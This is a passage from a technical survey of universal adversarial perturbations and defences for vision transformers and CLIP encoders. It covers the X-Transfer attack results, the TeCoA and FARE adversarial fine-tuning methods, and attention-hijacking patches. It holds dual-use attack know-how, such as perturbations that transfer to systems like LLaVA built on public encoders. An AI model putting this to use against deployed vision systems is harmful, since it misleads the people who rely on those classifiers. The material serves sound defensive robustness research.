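On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT beats CITRUS on both measures, even though its guarantee is stricter. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, SortNet certifies slightly more images than CITRUS but is 8 points less accurate on clean ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of SortNet's general type as the unquestioned leaders in image-specific certification at this setting. CITRUS still leads in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its central idea, leaving out each image's own perturbation, might also improve the newer losses.

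### Certified bounds and attack bounds

The CIFAR-10 certificates at ε = 8 use the same bound as the universal attacks of Shafahi and colleagues and of Benz and colleagues, so they address a realistic threat. The other colour-image certificates cover much smaller perturbations. Metzen and colleagues attacked TinyImageNet classifiers at ε = 20, but the certificates for that dataset only go up to ε = 1.

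A universal perturbation of that size would probably do little harm even to an undefended network. The undefended ImageNet network that Mummadi and colleagues tested had a universal robustness of 8.4. The networks and image sizes differ, but the comparison suggests that an undefended network with much higher clean accuracy might also be more accurate at ε = 1, although nobody could prove it.

Certified training offers nothing comparable for full-size ImageNet images at ε = 10. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and certified about 6% of them at ε = 1. Kaulen and colleagues report that progress at larger bounds has stalled. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they found only modest differences between the oldest IBP methods and the newest ones they tested.

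## Defending vision transformers and image-text classifiers

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on convolutional networks trained to recognise a fixed list of classes. Many newer classifiers use a vision transformer, and many are built on one of a few publicly released image encoders trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. An attacker can download the same encoders, so one universal perturbation may work against many classifiers.

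### How a vision transformer classifies an image

A vision transformer splits an image into small squares and encodes them with self-attention (*Patch-Fool*, 2022). Each square becomes a vector called a token, so a 224×224 image cut into 16×16 squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

Attention lets every token draw information from all the others. From each token, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention that token i pays to token j, and the resulting output for token i, are

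Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / [exp(qᵢ · k₁) + … + exp(qᵢ · kₙ)]

outputᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + … + Aᵢₙvₙ

The weights for each token add up to 1. Attention lets one square influence the whole image within a single layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. After the last layer, the network computes a score for each class from a summary of the tokens.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length. The image encoder is often a vision transformer. Training uses batches of images with their captions, and the loss for image i is

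−log { exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / [exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(sᵢ_b/τ)] }

Here sᵢₖ is the similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption k, b is the number of pairs in the batch, and τ is the temperature, a learned scale. The loss is low when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images.

To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP returns the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding (*Backdoor as Probe*, 2026). If the similarity is 0.28 for "dog" and 0.22 for "cat", the answer is "dog". The user can change the list of classes without retraining the model, which is known as zero-shot classification.

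Other systems reuse the same encoders. OpenFlamingo-3B and LLaVA-7B, two models that describe images and answer questions about them, both contain the same OpenAI image encoder. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers can typically obtain public pre-trained models but know little about the systems built from them. A universal perturbation that transfers between encoders is useful to such an attacker.

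### X-Transfer

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations using a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders. The untargeted attack looks for the pattern that makes the perturbed image's embedding least similar to the original's. Each step uses a quarter of the encoders, mainly those that the pattern currently fools least.

They computed the patterns on ImageNet pictures with ε = 12 and tested them on nine CLIP encoders (seven vision transformers and two convolutional networks) that they had not used in the attack. Their untargeted success rate is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes, which differs from the share of changed labels. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the rate is 60/80 = 75%.

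The table gives averages over the nine encoders. GTSRB contains traffic signs, Stanford Cars car models, and SUN397 scenes. The column for earlier attacks shows the best result on each dataset, and its last entry is the best average that any single attack achieved.

| Dataset | Earlier attacks, untargeted | X-Transfer with 16 encoders, untargeted | X-Transfer with 64 encoders, untargeted | X-Transfer with 64 encoders, targeted |
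|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| Food101 | 51.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| GTSRB | 73.5% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet | 40.4% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 39.2% | 52.1% | 64.6% | 54.5% |
| STL-10 | 28.2% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 92.7% |
| SUN397 | 37.9% | 50.7% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Average | 51.6% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 80.4% |

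Most of the improvement came from using more encoders. The same attack computed on a single encoder averaged 48.4%, slightly below the best earlier attack. With 16 encoders, choosing among them at random gave 66.9%, so the selection rule added only about 2 points.

For the targeted test, Huang and colleagues added one class to each dataset, described by a text of the attacker's choice, and counted how many images the encoder assigned to it, averaging over ten such texts. A targeted pattern computed on many CLIP encoders succeeded on more than half of ImageNet images when transferred to other CLIP encoders, whereas targeted patterns mostly failed to transfer in the earlier experiments with convolutional classifiers.

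The targeted rate is sometimes higher than the untargeted rate, most clearly on STL-10. The untargeted attack only pushes the embedding away from its original position, so the correct class may still be the nearest one. A label can also be correct by accident. One untargeted pattern made an OpenAI encoder classify 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as ships and 8.6% as airplanes. Even labeling every image a ship would be correct for a tenth of the test set.

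Patterns computed on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly against vision transformers, but patterns computed on transformers also worked against convolutional encoders. Testing a transformer only with patterns from a convolutional network would therefore overstate its robustness.

### Text-guided adversarial fine-tuning

Two methods harden a CLIP image encoder by continuing its training on perturbed images. *Backdoor as Probe* credits the earlier one, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, as the first to improve CLIP's zero-shot robustness. It applies the min-max objective of standard adversarial training to CLIP's similarity scores:

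min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over ξ of −log { exp(s(x + ξ, y)/τ) / sum over classes c of exp(s(x + ξ, c)/τ) } ]

Here θ denotes the image encoder's weights, and s(x + ξ, c) is the cosine similarity between the perturbed image and the text for class c. The training attack lowers the perturbed image's similarity to the text for its correct class y, and the update to θ raises it.

The loss requires labelled images and compares only the classes in the fine-tuning data. If those data put all sports cars in one class, the encoder can discard the details that distinguish one car model from another without raising the loss. This may explain why TeCoA generalises poorly to classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports. TeCoA also makes larger systems that contain the encoder work less well.

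### Keeping the original embeddings

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs neither labels nor class texts. It trains the new encoder g to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original encoder g₀ gave to the clean one:

min over θ of average over x of [ max over ξ of ‖g₀(x) − g(x + ξ)‖² ]

The attacker can choose ξ = 0, so the inner maximum is at least ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖². A low loss therefore also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values. Fine-tuning does not change the text encoder, so class texts that matched an image before should still match it afterwards, including texts for classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

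In *Robust CLIP*, the two hardened encoders made LLaVA equally robust to attacks on individual images, but LLaVA performed better on clean images with FARE. *Robustness in Both Domains* describes the loss of clean performance in such systems as minimal.

Adversarial fine-tuning can still greatly reduce zero-shot accuracy. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested several CLIP models that had been adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 65.43% to as low as 27.78% on a flower dataset, and from 52.07% to as low as 15.18% on Stanford Cars. These are the worst results across several methods and training bounds, and fine-tuning on a larger dataset might reduce accuracy less.

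### Universal perturbations against hardened encoders

Huang and colleagues also tested one encoder hardened with each method at ε = 2 against the ε = 12 patterns, patterns with a penalty on their ℓ2 length, and visible patches. The table gives the share of clean accuracy lost, averaged over the eight datasets. The figures for undefended encoders come from the 64-encoder patterns, which were probably also used on the hardened encoders, since the patch results match so closely.

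| Perturbation | Nine undefended encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of ε = 12 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Penalty on ℓ2 length | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Visible patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Both methods gave considerable protection against the ε = 12 patterns, although that bound was six times the one used in training. Accuracy fell least on STL-10 and most on traffic signs, where FARE lost 33.0% of its accuracy and TeCoA lost 17.9%.

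TeCoA may still be less accurate than FARE under attack despite its lower rates, because each rate is relative to the encoder's own clean accuracy. On Food101, FARE kept 82.1% of its clean accuracy and TeCoA kept 87.4%. If their clean accuracies were 80% and 70%, for example, FARE would classify 65.7% of perturbed images correctly and TeCoA 61.2%. TeCoA is more accurate under attack on this dataset only if its clean accuracy is at least 94% of FARE's.

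Huang and colleagues attribute the failure against patches and ℓ2 patterns to training that covered only small changes to each pixel. That is plausible, but neither attack had a fixed size limit. Both instead used a penalty on the length of the pattern or the area of the patch, which was weaker when the attack used more encoders. For patches, the penalty fell to a third of its value between 16 and 64 encoders, while success against undefended encoders rose from 49.9% to 96.0%. Larger patches may explain some of that increase, and a patch that hides most of the image would defeat any classifier.

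The more important limitation is that Huang and colleagues computed every pattern on undefended encoders. Their results show that ordinary patterns transfer poorly to the hardened encoders, TeCoA and FARE, but an attacker could download a hardened encoder and compute a new pattern on it. Searches found no published test of such an attack, so the size of the remaining risk is unknown. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (October 2026) attacked both kinds of encoder at bounds of 4, 16 and 64, but it used a separate perturbation for each image, so it does not measure this risk.

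### Restricting attention to a patch

*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes an attack that draws a transformer's attention to an adversarial patch. A patch covering 0.5% of the image, about the area of one of the 196 squares the transformer divides it into, could reduce accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

The softmax in the attention formula helps explain why such a small area can have such a large effect. Suppose the patch's token has a score qᵢ · kⱼ of 2 and the other 195 tokens have a score of 0. The patch receives exp(2)/[exp(2) + 195] = 3.7% of the attention. If its key becomes four times as long, its score rises to 8 and its share of the attention rises to 93.9%, so the output consists almost entirely of the patch's value vector.

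*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* proposes Smoothed Attention, which uses a temperature to even out the attention weights. Dividing the scores by 4 in this example would bring the patch's weight back to 3.7%. It would also flatten the differences between ordinary tokens, and the network needs those differences to focus on the object in the picture.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*, developed a defence specifically for universal patches. They found that a patch typically produces unusually long token vectors in the early layers, and that these attract an abnormal amount of attention. Their defence restricts the attention matrix, the table of all the weights Aᵢⱼ, so that the patch's region contributes less to the other tokens. Feature norm clipping relies on a similar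 observation about convolutional networks, but shortens the vectors themselves.

Yu and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, the restriction improved robustness to white-box universal patch attacks and kept satisfactory accuracy on clean images. Their abstract gives no figures to compare with those for clipping.

Like clipping, the restriction probably offers little against a faint pattern over the whole image. Suppose such a pattern adds the same vector u to every token's value and leaves the attention weights alone. Because the weights add up to 1, each output becomes

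Aᵢ₁(v₁ + u) + … + Aᵢₙ(vₙ + u) = outputᵢ + u

The pattern passes through in full, although no token receives more attention than before. Real patterns affect tokens less evenly.

TeCoA and FARE have the opposite weakness: they resisted the faint patterns in Huang and colleagues' test but failed against patches. Many CLIP encoders are vision transformers, so a defender could add an attention restriction to a hardened encoder. The defender would then need to test the combination against both faint patterns and patches computed on the defended encoder.
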